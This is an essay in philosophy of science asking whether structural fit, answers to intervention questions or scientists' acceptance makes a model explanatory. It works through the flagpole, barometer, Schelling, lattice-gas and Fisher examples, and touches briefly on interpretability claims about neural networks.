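# What makes a model explanatory: structural fit, intervention and the acceptance of scientists

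## What is in dispute when a model is called explanatory?

Scientists often use models to explain things, and philosophers of science disagree about what makes a model explanatory. A model can predict a system's behaviour accurately without showing why the system behaves that way, so an explanatory model must have something that a merely predictive one lacks. Some philosophers think this is a structure that the model shares with the system. Others think it is what the model implies about how the system would change if someone intervened on it. A more deflationary answer is that a model explains when the relevant scientists accept it as an explanation. The dispute now bears on artificial neural networks, because researchers offer simple models to explain how these networks compute.

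### Models, laws and truth

A scientific model usually represents a selected part of the world, called its target system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists the billiard-ball model of a gas, Bohr's model of the atom and the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey among the standard examples. The explanandum is the fact or pattern that someone wants explained, and the explanans is whatever explains it.

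Bokulich (2017), in *Models and Explanation*, describes a species of sparrow whose plumage varies from pale to dark, although colour has no bearing on fitness. In a game-theoretic model of the birds, dark plumage is a badge of status. Dark birds displace pale ones at food sources, and the badge spares both unnecessary fights. The model shows that this arrangement is stable. The target system is the sparrow population, the explanandum is its mix of colours, and the explanans appeals to a game whose players are clearly unlike real birds.

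That last feature is normal. Modellers idealize, simplifying or distorting the target on purpose to make it easier to work with. A physicist may treat an ice rink as frictionless, and an economist may treat buyers as omniscient. Some models go further and include fictions, parts that the modellers know the target does not have. Idealizations and fictions are puzzling if an explanation has to be true, though they would not be if the only aim were prediction.

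The classic statement of that demand comes from Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. On their deductive-nomological account ("nomological" means roughly "involving laws"), an explanation is an argument. Its premises state particular conditions and general laws, and its conclusion describes the explanandum. Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements:

- the conclusion follows logically from the premises;
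- the premises include at least one general law, and the derivation needs it;
- observation or experiment could in principle test the premises;
- the premises are true.

Hempel and Oppenheim's "Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (1948) opens with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops briefly and then climbs. The glass warms first and expands, which gives the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than the glass. Both the drop and the rise follow from the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about the thermometer.

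The requirement that explanations be true creates a problem for models. Bokulich quotes the philosopher Julian Reiss, who identified three claims about economics that many people accept but that cannot all be true: economic models are false, economic models explain, and only true accounts explain. Reiss thinks none of the proposed solutions works, but most of the field has adopted one. One camp holds that only the true parts of a model explain and that the false parts are harmless, while the other holds that in some cases the falsehoods are essential to the explanation.

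### The flagpole and its shadow

The deductive account has a separate problem, which has nothing to do with idealization. Let a flagpole of height *h* stand on level ground with the sun at an angle *θ* above the horizon, and let *s* be the length of the shadow. Since light travels in straight lines,

*s* = *h* / tan *θ*.

When the sun is at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. The pole's height and the sun's position explain the shadow's length. But the same law rearranges to *h* = *s* tan *θ*, so the pole's height can also be deduced from the shadow's length and the sun's position. This second argument is valid, has true premises and needs the law. Taken literally, the four requirements therefore imply that the shadow explains the pole's height.

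Hardly anyone accepts that the length of a shadow explains the height of the pole that casts it. Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)* credits the example to Sylvain Bromberger. It became the stock illustration of explanatory asymmetry, in which each fact can be deduced from the other but only one explains the other. Salmon attributes the asymmetry to causation, since the pole causes the shadow and the shadow does not cause the pole. He treats the barometer the same way. A sharp fall in its reading may be a reliable sign of a storm, but it does not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both.

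Irrelevant premises raise a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives another of Salmon's examples: no man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, therefore he does not become pregnant. The deduction is sound, but the pills do not explain why Jones does not become pregnant.

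These cases count against a central claim of Hempel and Oppenheim's account, that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether people know the outcome before they assemble the premises. We can work out a pole's height from its shadow and predict a storm from a barometer, but the shadow doesn't explain the height and the barometer doesn't explain the storm. Explanation must therefore differ from prediction in something other than the logic of the derivation.

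(The flagpole makes trouble for the truth requirement too, although philosophers seldom use it for that. The derivation treats light as straight rays. According to wave optics, Bokulich points out, there are no light rays, even though they seem central to the explanation of shadows. Read strictly, then, the *good* derivation also rests on a falsehood.)

### Predicting a pattern and knowing what it depends on

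A model that reproduces or predicts a pattern without explaining it is called phenomenological, though some philosophers apply the term to any model that describes only the observable properties of its target and posits no hidden mechanism, and others to models that are independent of theory. In arguments about explanation, calling a model phenomenological is mostly a judgment that it is useful for prediction but gives no insight into why the pattern occurs. Bokulich points out that several very different processes can produce the same pattern, so reproducing the pattern does not show that a model has captured the process at work in the target.

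People disagree about which models are explanatory. Hodgkin and Huxley's mathematical model of the nerve impulse drew on basic laws of physics and chemistry, and it let them derive many electrical features of neurons. The philosopher Carl Craver nonetheless classed it as phenomenological rather than explanatory, because it did not accurately describe the underlying mechanism. Someone who thinks that explanation is derivation from laws would have much less reason to deny that the model is explanatory.

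The tides are a clearer example. Salmon recounts that long before Newton, mariners knew how the tides followed the moon's position and phase. They could have built deductions of the approved form from that regularity, but they neither had nor claimed to have an explanation of the tides.

One popular view is that the mariners lacked a way to answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions, or w-questions. The term comes from James Woodward's account of explanation, on which an explanation enables people to see how the explanandum would have differed if the factors it cites had been different. The mariners' rule covers only the moon as it is, whereas Newton's theory can be used to work out how high the tides would run if the moon were heavier or farther away. The flagpole equation also answers w-questions. If the pole were half as tall, its shadow would be half as long, and if the sun dropped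 from 45 to 30 degrees, the shadow of the 10-metre pole would grow to about 17 metres.

W-questions alone do not determine the direction of explanation, though. The rearranged equation also gives a shorter pole for a shorter shadow, but this is wrong as a claim about what would happen, because a screen that blocks part of the light changes the shadow and leaves the pole as it was. An account based on w-questions therefore needs a rule for which suppositions count. Woodward allows only changes made by intervention, meaning changes that affect the outcome only through the factor changed. Bokulich keeps the w-questions but drops that restriction to allow explanations that do not cite causes, so she needs another way to rule out explaining the pole's height by the shadow's length.

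### Three questions that often run together

Arguments about whether a model is explanatory tend to mix up three questions: what makes a model explanatory, how anyone finds out that it is, and who sets the standard. An answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to another.

An exchange about flagpoles shows how easily the question of how we find out the direction of an explanation becomes confused with the question of what makes that direction correct. Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, asks what the source of the asymmetry is, how people can tell which direction is right, and whether there is an objectively correct direction. He then describes methods for inferring causal direction from observation alone. Across poles of various heights observed at various times of day, height is uncorrelated with the angle of the sun, while the length of the shadow varies with both. Causally independent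 factors should normally be statistically independent, so the pattern indicates that height and angle are the causes and the shadow is the effect. Woodward regards such patterns as part of the worldly infrastructure that supports claims about direction, and he takes this to count against philosophers who trace the direction to human psychology or interests.

Elliott and Lange, in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, reply that this does not follow. Pragmatists, who hold that people supply the direction, can accept that the statistics track people's judgements about it. To refute them, Woodward would have to show that direction *consists in* facts independent of psychology, not just that it can be detected reliably. Elliott and Lange also describe a case in which someone blows up flagpoles over the course of a day and, by coincidence, the heights of the poles under observation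 end up correlated with the angle of the sun. This spoils the evidence for the direction, but the poles presumably still cause the shadows. The example seems right, but Woodward never promised a definition of causal direction, and he explicitly says that the patterns he relies on need not hold everywhere.

Salmon describes a split in the 1950s and 1960s over who sets the standard for an explanation. Logical empiricists looked for objective features that make something a genuine scientific explanation, while philosophers of ordinary language judged an explanation by the interests and background knowledge of the person asking. The second group was surely right that an answer can satisfy one person and be useless to another, but that concerns what to tell a particular person. Bromberger analysed in detail what happens when one person explains something to another, but he still assumed the notion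 of a *right answer*, which Hempel and Oppenheim had set out to define.

Peña and Wright, in *Philosophical Problems in Science* (2023), think nobody can sort good explanations from bad ones without first knowing what explanations are. The flagpole example gives some reason for doubt. People confidently reject the shadow as an explanation of the flagpole's height without an agreed theory of explanation, and philosophers then use that reaction to test their theories. Judgement evidently serves as evidence about what explains, but whether it does more than that is disputed.

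### Which comes first, explaining or acceptance?

Scientists generally accept the models that explain, and this could be true for two reasons. A model may explain because it meets a standard that does not depend on what scientists think, and they accept it because it explains. Or their acceptance may make the model explanatory, in which case the community as a whole could not be wrong about whether it explains.

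The two views usually yield the same list of explanatory models, but they differ over mistakes. Hempel and Oppenheim considered an explanation that was well supported at an earlier stage of science but that later findings undermined. They thought it absurd to say that the explanation had been correct and then stopped being correct. In their view, it had seemed likely to be correct but never was. They argued directly against requiring only strong evidence instead of truth, but their argument works equally well against requiring only acceptance. Bokulich similarly calls "explanation" a success term, meaning that a genuine explanation must be right, in some sense that philosophers still have to spell out.

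The argument relies on how people ordinarily talk, and a defender of acceptance could say that such talk only records today's community overruling an earlier one. The argument also relies on truth, which is a problem if false models can explain. Alfred Wegener's model of continental drift was strictly false, and plate tectonics has replaced it, so by Hempel and Oppenheim's fourth requirement it never explained anything. Yet Bokulich reports Ernan McMullin's view that the model gave genuine insight into why the continents seem to fit together, because it captured key features of the real structure.

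So anyone who sides with McMullin, and who also holds that whether a model explains does not depend on scientists accepting it, needs a substitute for the plain truth of the premises. The obvious candidates are structural fit and correct answers to w-questions. King (2016), in *On Structural Accounts of Model-Explanations*, doubts that structural fit is an adequate substitute. If every model passes the structural test, and the remaining test is little more than a judgement about what contemporary science finds adequate, then a model explains if and only if current science considers it explanatory, and the philosopher has not analysed explanation at all. One intermediate position is that a community's interests determine which kinds of factor are relevant to a question, while the world determines the answer.

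### Claims about neural networks

An interpretability claim offers a simpler model to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. The network, which is the target system, is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs through a series of layers, using numerical settings learned from data rather than chosen by a programmer. A component is a part of this computation that researchers can single out, such as an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cites a well-known example, where the behaviour to be explained is a language model's ability to complete a sentence like "After Ann and Tom had eaten, Tom thanked" with "Ann". The proposed explanation is a short procedure: some components detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers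 can read every activation, meaning every value the network computes on a particular input, exactly, so they don't lack data. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish explanations that only reproduce the network's outputs from those whose intermediate steps also match the network's own. This is close to the old distinction between phenomenological and explanatory models. On who decides whether the match is good enough, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative and more reliant on human judgement of experiments than on mathematical principles.

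## Does sharing a target's structure make a model explanatory?

A model has structural fit when the relations among its parts match the relations among the target's parts. The London Underground map, for example, shows stations connected in the right order, although the distances are wrong. Structural fit seems a promising test of explanation, because a model that reproduced a pattern in a way unrelated to how the target produces it would presumably fail the test.

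Most of the literature on structural fit is about what makes a model *represent* its target. This is less demanding than explaining the target, since even a bad model can be a model of something. Not all of the standard objections to structural accounts of representation therefore apply to explanation, but some are more serious there.

### Matching two structures

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) gives the usual definition of a structure, taken from set theory and logic, as a set of objects together with one or more relations on them. It doesn't matter what the objects are or what the relations mean. Each relation is simply the list of pairs (or triples, or longer sequences) of objects for which it holds.

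Take a food chain with three members, grass, rabbit and fox:

feeds = {(grass, rabbit), (rabbit, fox)}.

Now take three water tanks, A, B and C:

drains into = {(A, B), (B, C)}.

We can pair tank A with grass, B with the rabbit and C with the fox. Each tank then has exactly one partner, nothing in the food chain is left out, and one tank drains into another exactly when the first tank's partner feeds the second's. A pairing like this is an isomorphism, and two structures are isomorphic if at least one such pairing exists. Pairing A with the rabbit and B with grass would fail, because A drains into B but rabbits do not feed grass. Conclusions about how the tanks are connected carry over to the food chain. For example, every route from A to C passes through B, so every route from grass to fox passes through the rabbit.

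This is too strict for most of science. If we add hares, which eat the same grass and feed the same foxes, the four species can't be matched one-to-one with the three tanks. There is still a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves the relation but may send several objects to one, because rabbit and hare can both map to tank B. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* illustrates another weakening, partial isomorphism, with the billiard-ball model of a gas. The masses and velocities of the balls correspond to those of the atoms, their colours correspond to nothing, and nobody yet knows whether some of their other properties correspond to anything. A partial isomorphism distinguishes these three groups, so a model can fit its target while some of the correspondence is still undecided.

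Ronald Giere thought that structure was often the wrong thing to compare. Scientists model water in a pipe as a continuous fluid, although water is a collection of molecules, and the model is valuable because it behaves like water despite its different structure. Giere proposed comparing models and targets by their similarity instead, in stated respects and to stated degrees. In one of his examples, the respects are the positions and velocities of the Earth and Moon, and the degree is "very close" to those of two particles in a Newtonian model.

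### A score for similarity

Giere said little about how to measure similarity. In *Getting Serious About Similarity* (2012), Weisberg proposed a formula adapted from the psychological theory in Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977). It adds up the relevant features that the model and the target share and subtracts those that only one of them has. Weisberg also separates attributes, which are a system's states and patterns, from mechanisms, which are the rules that produce them.

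Weisberg's running example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling wanted to know whether a city could segregate even if nobody strongly preferred a segregated neighbourhood. The model has two kinds of agent on a grid. An agent stays if at least 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. In one run, 2,000 agents started at random positions on a 51-by-51 grid and had settled into segregated clusters after 14 steps. Weisberg holds that if this process is part of why Philadelphia is segregated, the model is similar to Philadelphia, though neither true of it nor isomorphic to it.

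For a model *m* and a target *t*, the formula is

*S*(*m*, *t*) = ω*f*(Mₐ ∩ Tₐ) + ρ*f*(Mₘ ∩ Tₘ) − α*f*(Mₐ − Tₐ) − β*f*(Mₘ − Tₘ) − γ*f*(Tₐ − Mₐ) − δ*f*(Tₘ − Mₘ).

M and T are the sets of features of the model and the target, and the subscripts *a* and *m* stand for attributes and mechanisms. The sign ∩ means the features two sets share, and a minus sign between sets means the features in the first but not the second. The function *f* gives more weight to more important features. The Greek letters are the weights of the six terms, and they depend on the model's purpose.

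Weisberg does not score Schelling's model, but a short list of features can show how the arithmetic works. The irregular grid and the overly simple rule are Weisberg's own examples of mismatch, and the other features are only illustrative.

| Term | What it covers | Schelling's model and Philadelphia | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mₐ ∩ Tₐ | attributes of both | segregated clusters; the observed level of contact between groups | 2 |
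| Mₘ ∩ Tₘ | mechanisms of both | people leave areas where few neighbours are like them | 1 |
| Mₐ − Tₐ | attributes of the model only | a perfectly regular grid | 1 |
| Mₘ − Tₘ | mechanisms of the model only | everyone follows the same simple rule | 1 |
| Tₐ − Mₐ | attributes of the target only | more than two groups | 1 |
| Tₘ − Mₘ | mechanisms of the target only | prices limit where people can move | 1 |

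If every feature and every term counts equally, Weisberg's formula can be written as the number of shared features divided by the total number of features, which lies between 0 and 1. Here it is 3/7, or about 0.43. Someone who only wants to show how segregation *could* arise needs a model with the right attributes and any plausible mechanism. Weisberg's ratio for that purpose is the number of shared attributes divided by the number of attributes in the model, which is 2/3, or about 0.67.

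If Philadelphians never moved for Schelling's reason and something else produced the clusters, the model would not explain the city's segregation, however well it reproduced it. But the full score would drop only to 2/7, about 0.29, and the score for how segregation could arise would not change. Giving the mechanism a very large weight would fix this. That seems right, but the reason is that the explanandum is supposed to depend on that mechanism, which someone has to judge before calculating the score.

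Weisberg says that, ideally, background theory supplies the weights. In biology and the social sciences it often can't, and then the weights reflect the aims and habits of a scientific community. Two scientists who agree on all the facts can therefore still disagree about how similar a model is to its target. Weisberg adds that the choice of weights is partly empirical, since some weightings serve a given aim better than others.

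It is also unclear what "shared" means. The level of contact between groups in the model will never exactly equal the level in Philadelphia. Khosrowi (2018), in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, considers whether shared features must be identical, close enough in quantity, or similar enough, and finds problems with each as a general definition. Most successful models would score badly if the features had to be identical, and the formula would define similarity in terms of similarity if they only had to be similar. Khosrowi would let the relation vary with the kind of model, the feature and the goal. This is sensible, but it abandons the idea of a single relation that all successful models have to their targets.

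### Fit has no direction

If the tanks are isomorphic to the food chain, the food chain is isomorphic to the tanks, and everything is isomorphic to itself. Nelson Goodman used these two facts to argue against the idea that representation is resemblance, since a portrait represents its sitter but not the other way around. Mauricio Suárez and other philosophers applied this criticism to scientific models. It also applies to explanation. If structural fit were enough, the food chain would explain the tanks, and each would explain itself.

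One response is that similarity can be asymmetric. Weisberg reports that Tversky's subjects judged North Korea to be more like China than China was like North Korea. Tversky's formula allows this if features peculiar to the first country count more heavily than features peculiar to the second. Suppose the countries share five features, North Korea has one of its own and China has four, and the first country's peculiar features have a weight of 1 and the second's a weight of 0.5. Then North Korea's similarity to China is 5 − 1 − 2 = 2, while China's similarity to North Korea is 5 − 4 − 0.5 = 0.5. But the direction of this asymmetry depends on which country has more features of its own, which has nothing to do with which of two things explains the other. The formula also makes everything maximally similar to itself.

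A better response includes the modeller. On Giere's later view, an agent uses a model to represent part of the world for some purpose, and hypothesizes how the two are alike. Structuralists can say the same, with isomorphism in place of similarity. Representation then runs from model to target because ecologists use tanks to think about foxes, not the reverse. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the agent's intention then makes the model a representation, which leaves similarity or isomorphism as only a standard of accuracy or one style of representing among others.

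But the modeller's purpose doesn't settle the direction of explanation *within* the target, which was the problem with the flagpole. A structuralist can treat the relation among the pole's height, the sun's angle and the shadow's length as a list of triples, such as (10 metres, 45 degrees, 10 metres). A model can match the whole list, but nothing in the list marks the shadow's length as the thing to be explained. The structuralist can add a second relation, *depends on*, that links the shadow's length to the height and the angle but not the other way round. A model that matches both relations will get the direction right. But then the dependence seems to provide the explanation, and the fit only ensures that the model represents the dependence correctly.

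### Resemblance is cheap

Goodman also complained that any two things resemble each other in some respect. Among a green square, a red square and a red circle, the squares are alike in shape and the red figures are alike in colour. There is no fact about which pair is more alike until someone says whether shape or colour matters.

Isomorphism is rarer, but still too common to be sufficient for explanation. A swinging pendulum has the same mathematical structure as an electric circuit with a capacitor and a coil, and the inverse-square law of gravity has the same form as the law of attraction between charges. Mathematicians studied non-Euclidean geometries long before Einstein used them to describe spacetime. If matching structure were enough, the geometry would have explained gravity before anyone connected the two.

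Giere's respects and degrees, Weisberg's weights and the modeller's hypothesis all answer this complaint by restricting which similarities count, and in practice this works well. Scientists who study the Moon's orbit ignore irrelevant similarities, such as the fact that philosophers have written about both the Moon and a two-particle model. But the restriction usually comes from what the scientist already knows about the target.

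Suárez also objects that isomorphism is all or nothing. A model that gets its target slightly wrong isn't isomorphic to it, and so would not represent it at all. This matters for a theory of representation, which has to allow for *mis*representation, but the modeller's hypothesis answers the objection, since a hypothesis can be false. It matters less for a theory of explanation, where one might say that a model with the wrong structure fails to explain. The harder cases for a theory of explanation are models that are wrong on purpose and seem to explain anyway. Physicists treat the Sun as a perfect sphere, for example, and some models in statistical mechanics have infinitely many particles. Partial isomorphism can allow for what a model leaves out, but it is unclear how it could allow for what a model distorts.

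### Newman's argument, with four objects

The most damaging objection predates the modern debate and comes from Newman's (1928) *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. Bertrand Russell held that we know nothing about the world beyond our perceptions except its structure. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about it, because any collection of things can have any structure if there are the right number of them.

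One of Newman's examples is a society of four people, A, B, C and D. A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A, and the other two pairs are strangers. Draw a dot for each person and a line for each acquaintance, and the result is a ring. Now take four things with nothing obvious in common: a spoon, a candle, the Eiffel Tower and Mars. Pair them with A, B, C and D in that order, and define a relation, call it *R*, as the one that holds between

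- the spoon and the candle,
- the candle and the Eiffel Tower,
- the Eiffel Tower and Mars,
- Mars and the spoon,

and between no other pair. The four objects under *R* are isomorphic to the four people. The ring is nothing special, either. Four objects make six pairs, and a two-way relation either holds or fails for each pair, so there are 2⁶ = 64 such relations on them. Three of the 64 are rings, and the other 61 exist just as surely. To be told that *some* relation arranges these objects in a ring is to learn only that there are four of them.

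Every model with the right number of parts will therefore pass a structural test that lets the tester pick any relation.

The objection that *R* is just a made-up list, and that fit should involve only real relations, is weaker than it looks. Newman anticipated this objection, and Demopoulos and Friedman show its weakness in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. In Newman's example, one object is related to each of three others. If we name that object with a Roman letter and the others with Greek letters, the list coincides with a real relation, *has a name from a different alphabet*. We can do the same with the ring. If we put red stickers on the spoon and the Eiffel Tower and blue stickers on the candle and Mars, *has a sticker of a different colour* holds for exactly the four pairs in *R*.

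One possible reply is that fit should involve only *important* relations, and that sticker colours are unimportant. Newman thought that Russell could not say this. If all we know about a relation is which things it connects, *R* and its rivals look alike, so importance would have to be a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, which Newman found absurd.

But most modellers are not in Russell's position. An ecologist who asks whether tanks fit a food chain already knows what *feeds* means and can go and watch the foxes. Newman allowed for this: a claim about the structure that a *given, definite* relation sets up is a real claim, and it can be false. Whether four particular people form a ring of acquaintances is something to find out by asking them. I think this reply succeeds, and it shows what a structural test needs. Someone has to name the relations before checking the fit, and the reason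 for choosing *feeds* over a made-up list of pairs with the same structure can't itself be structural. (A comparable triviality result exists for neural networks, where researchers have some freedom over which internal states to match with which parts of a model.)

The target raises a similar difficulty. An isomorphism holds between two structures, but a population of rabbits isn't a set of ordered pairs until someone describes it as one, and people can do that in many ways. Patrick Suppes proposed comparing the model with a structured record of the data instead. This makes the comparison well defined but doesn't show whether the model is explanatory, because a phenomenological model can match the data too.

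### Minimal models

The objections so far suggest that structural fit is not enough on its own to make a model explanatory. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) go further and argue that some models are explanatory for reasons other than the features they share with real systems.

Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a crude computer model of a fluid. Povich (2016) describes how it works in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*. Particles sit on a hexagonal grid, and each has one of six directions and moves one place that way at every step. If particles collide and their momenta cancel out, their directions turn by 60 degrees. Real fluids don't work like this, but with thousands of particles and some averaging, the overall motion closely resembles that of real fluids, and flow through a simulated pipe has the same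 parabolic profile as smooth flow through a real one.

Batterman and Rice accept that the model and real fluids share some features. In both, particles affect only their near neighbours, the number of particles and the total momentum stay constant, and no direction is special. But they deny that listing these features accounts for the model's power to explain. On their view, one also has to know why those features are necessary for the flow pattern, why all the other details are irrelevant, and why such different fluids share the features.

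Batterman and Rice use the renormalization group, a mathematical procedure for removing detail. Applied to a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, the procedure replaces every block of four with a single magnet that points the way most of the four did, choosing at random if there is a tie. It then rescales the grid to its old spacing and repeats, so that 64 magnets become 16 and then 4. Under the right conditions the large-scale behaviour survives, so the discarded detail made no difference to it. Systems belong to the same universality class if they reach the same end state, which further rounds leave unchanged. The lattice gas is in the same class as many real fluids, and Batterman and Rice think this is why such a caricature can explain how they flow.

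Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raises three objections to Batterman and Rice's account. First, if belonging to the same class as water allows the lattice gas to explain water, it should also allow water to explain the lattice gas, but scientists don't explain models that way. Second, membership in a class is a feature that the model shares with its target, so the account may reduce to the kind that Batterman and Rice reject. Third, Lange sees no reason why an explanation that cites a symmetry must also explain why the symmetry is there, since an explanation can raise a further question without being incomplete.

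McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, defends Batterman and Rice by changing the explanandum. McKenna argues that they want to explain why many physically different systems behave alike, not why water in particular flows as it does. In that explanation the lattice gas is not the explanans and water is not the explanandum, so Lange's question about which explains the other does not arise. This answers the asymmetry objection, but if the model isn't what explains, the case no longer shows that a *model* can explain without sharing the relevant features of its target. McKenna also argues that without the renormalization procedure, the likeness between the lattice gas and real fluids might be a helpful coincidence. That is a good reason to want the procedure before trusting the model, but it concerns how people find out that the model explains, and Lange could accept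 it.

Povich agrees with Lange and adds a positive account. Renormalization shows that the details are irrelevant and that the fluids share the three features, but not why. Finding out why requires looking at particular fluids. Many liquid crystals, for instance, have rod-shaped particles that tend to line up in one direction, so these fluids lack the symmetry, and the standard equations for fluids need extra terms to describe them. On Povich's view, the shared features explain because the flow depends on them, and we can use a model that represents this dependence to answer w-questions about what would happen without them.

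Batterman and Rice's other example fits this reading well. Ronald Fisher explained why so many species have about as many males as females. When males are scarce, a son has better mating prospects than a daughter, so parents who tend to have sons leave more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. The same happens with daughters when females are scarce. The balance depends on the resources needed to rear each sex. If a son takes *C*ₘ and a daughter *C*f, the proportion of daughters settles at *C*ₘ / (*C*ₘ + *C*f). If both take the same amount, half the offspring will be daughters, and if sons take twice as much, two thirds will be. Fisher's model leaves out nearly everything about actual animals, but it shares this dependence with the populations it explains.

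### Necessary, though not sufficient?

Povich notes that someone could hold that accurate representation is necessary but not sufficient for explanation, and that Batterman and Rice seem close to this view. The view is attractive because a perfect match with the data, or with the flagpole equation, can still explain nothing, so fit is not sufficient. Yet even the lattice gas, which its admirers chose because it looks nothing like a fluid, shares three features with a fluid.

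The best case against the claim that a model must share its target's structure to explain comes from Rice's later paper, *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. Rice argues that many idealized models distort their targets throughout, so nobody can separate an accurate part that explains from a harmless inaccurate part. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to match models and targets piece by piece, but less of a problem for someone who requires only that the explanandum depend on the same factors in both, because a model can misdescribe every particle in a fluid and still correctly imply that the flow would change if one direction were special.

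The plausibility of the necessity claim therefore depends on how much fit it requires. Requiring full isomorphism would rule out most idealized models, and requiring only some shared relation is too weak because Newman's construction always provides one. An intermediate version, which requires a model to share the relations on which the explanandum depends, is probably true. But a relation of dependence can have exactly the same structure as an arbitrary list of pairs, so we can't distinguish them by structure alone.

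## Does a model explain by showing what interventions would change?

James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers a way to pick out the relations on which an explanandum depends, which structure alone can't do. Roughly, an outcome depends on a factor if the outcome would change when that factor is changed and nothing else that bears on the outcome is. A model explains if it correctly implies what such changes would do. Most of the difficulty is in the requirement that nothing else bearing on the outcome is changed.

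### A barometer and a storm

Imagine a town where air pressure alone determines both the reading on the harbour barometer and the strength of the wind. Let *P* be the pressure and *B* the reading, both in hectopascals, and let *W* be the wind speed in kilometres per hour. The numbers are invented, and real weather is much less tidy:

*B* = *P*

*W* = 2 × (1010 − *P*)

Someone who records only readings and winds will notice that they are perfectly correlated, and might propose the model *W* = 2 × (1010 − *B*).

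| Situation | Pressure | Reading | Actual wind | Wind according to the reading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1010 | 1010 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1000 | 1000 | 20 | 20 |
| Wednesday | 990 | 990 | 40 | 40 |
| Thursday | 980 | 980 | 60 | 60 |
| Tuesday, if someone turns the needle to 980 | 1000 | 980 | 20 | 60 |
| Tuesday, if the pressure drops to 980 | 980 | 980 | 60 | 60 |

The reading model fits all four days without error, and more days of the same kind would not count against it. But if someone turns the needle to 980 on Tuesday, the model implies a 60-kilometre wind, while the actual wind stays at 20. The model predicts storms well but does not explain them, because it is wrong about what happens when someone changes the reading.

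The last row shows why "intervention" must be defined carefully. The reading falls, the wind rises, and the reading model gives the right answer, but only because a change in pressure caused both.

### What counts as an intervention

Woodward defines an intervention on a variable *X* with respect to an outcome *Y* by means of a further variable *I*, the intervention variable. Here *X* is the barometer reading, *Y* is the wind, and *I* could be the position of someone's hand on the needle. *I* has to meet four conditions:

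- *I* causes *X*. The hand moves the needle.
- For some values of *I*, *X* depends only on *I* and no longer on its usual causes. While the hand grips the needle, the pressure can't move it.
- *I* affects *Y*, if at all, only by a route that goes through *X*. The hand does not stir up the wind in some other way.
- *I* is statistically independent of any cause of *Y* that acts by a route that does not go through *X*. The hand does not tend to turn the needle down on days when the pressure is low.

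Lowering the reading by lowering the town's air pressure violates the third condition. The fourth condition is easier to overlook. Suppose the harbour master's knee aches when the pressure falls, and she turns the needle down on those days. Turning the needle has no effect on the wind, but strong winds will still follow low settings. She could avoid this by tossing a coin to decide when to turn the needle. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* treats the randomized experiment as a paradigm of intervention.

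The definition uses the word "cause", so it can't reduce causation to something else, and Woodward doesn't offer it as a reduction. But it isn't circular in a damaging way. To find out whether the needle affects the wind, we need to know already what moves the needle and what else affects the wind, but not whether the needle does.

The intervention also doesn't have to be one that anyone can carry out. Jäntgen (2021) explains in *Facing asymmetry* that Woodward requires only that it be logically possible and well defined, so that it makes sense to ask what would happen. Nobody can make the Moon heavier, but we can still ask what that would do to the tides. This matters for the dispute over acceptance because what the wind would do if someone turned the needle doesn't depend on what meteorologists think.

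Woodward then defines a *direct cause* relative to a chosen set of variables. *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y*, or the probabilities of its values, while other interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed. In the set of pressure, reading and wind, pressure is a direct cause of wind because lowering the pressure while holding the needle still would increase the wind. The reading is not a direct cause of wind, because turning the needle while holding the pressure fixed would not change the wind.

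Now add the difference in pressure between the town and the open sea, and suppose that this difference drives the wind. If it stays fixed, changing the town's pressure no longer changes the wind, so pressure is no longer a direct cause. It is still a *contributing cause*, which acts through a chain of direct causes. (There must also be an intervention on it that changes the outcome while everything off the chain stays fixed.)

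Michael Strevens objected that this makes causation relative to one's perspective, since whether something is a cause could depend on which variables someone lists. Woodward responded by modifying the definition, so that something is a contributing cause if it qualifies relative to at least one set of variables. Strevens thought this failed, while *Interventionism Defended* argues that his argument is unsound. The relativity of *direct* causes, at least, seems harmless. Adding a variable describes the same weather in more detail, and a cause that looked direct may turn out to act through intermediate steps.

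### Invariance and depth

In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) give explanations a standard form in which the explanandum follows from the values of some explanans variables and a generalization connecting them to the explanandum variable. This resembles Hempel and Oppenheim's deductions, but the generalization has to be *invariant*, not necessarily a law. An invariant generalization would still hold under at least some interventions that change the explanandum.

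Hitchcock and Woodward's example is a plant whose height depends on water and fertilizer. Suppose, with invented coefficients, that its height in centimetres is 2 × (litres of water) + 5 × (grams of fertilizer), so 10 litres and 4 grams give 40 centimetres. If 12 litres with the same fertilizer would in fact have given about 44 centimetres, the equation helps to explain the plant's height, even though it fails for other species and for plants submerged in a metre of floodwater. The barometer equation explains nothing, because it fails whenever someone turns the needle to a new reading.

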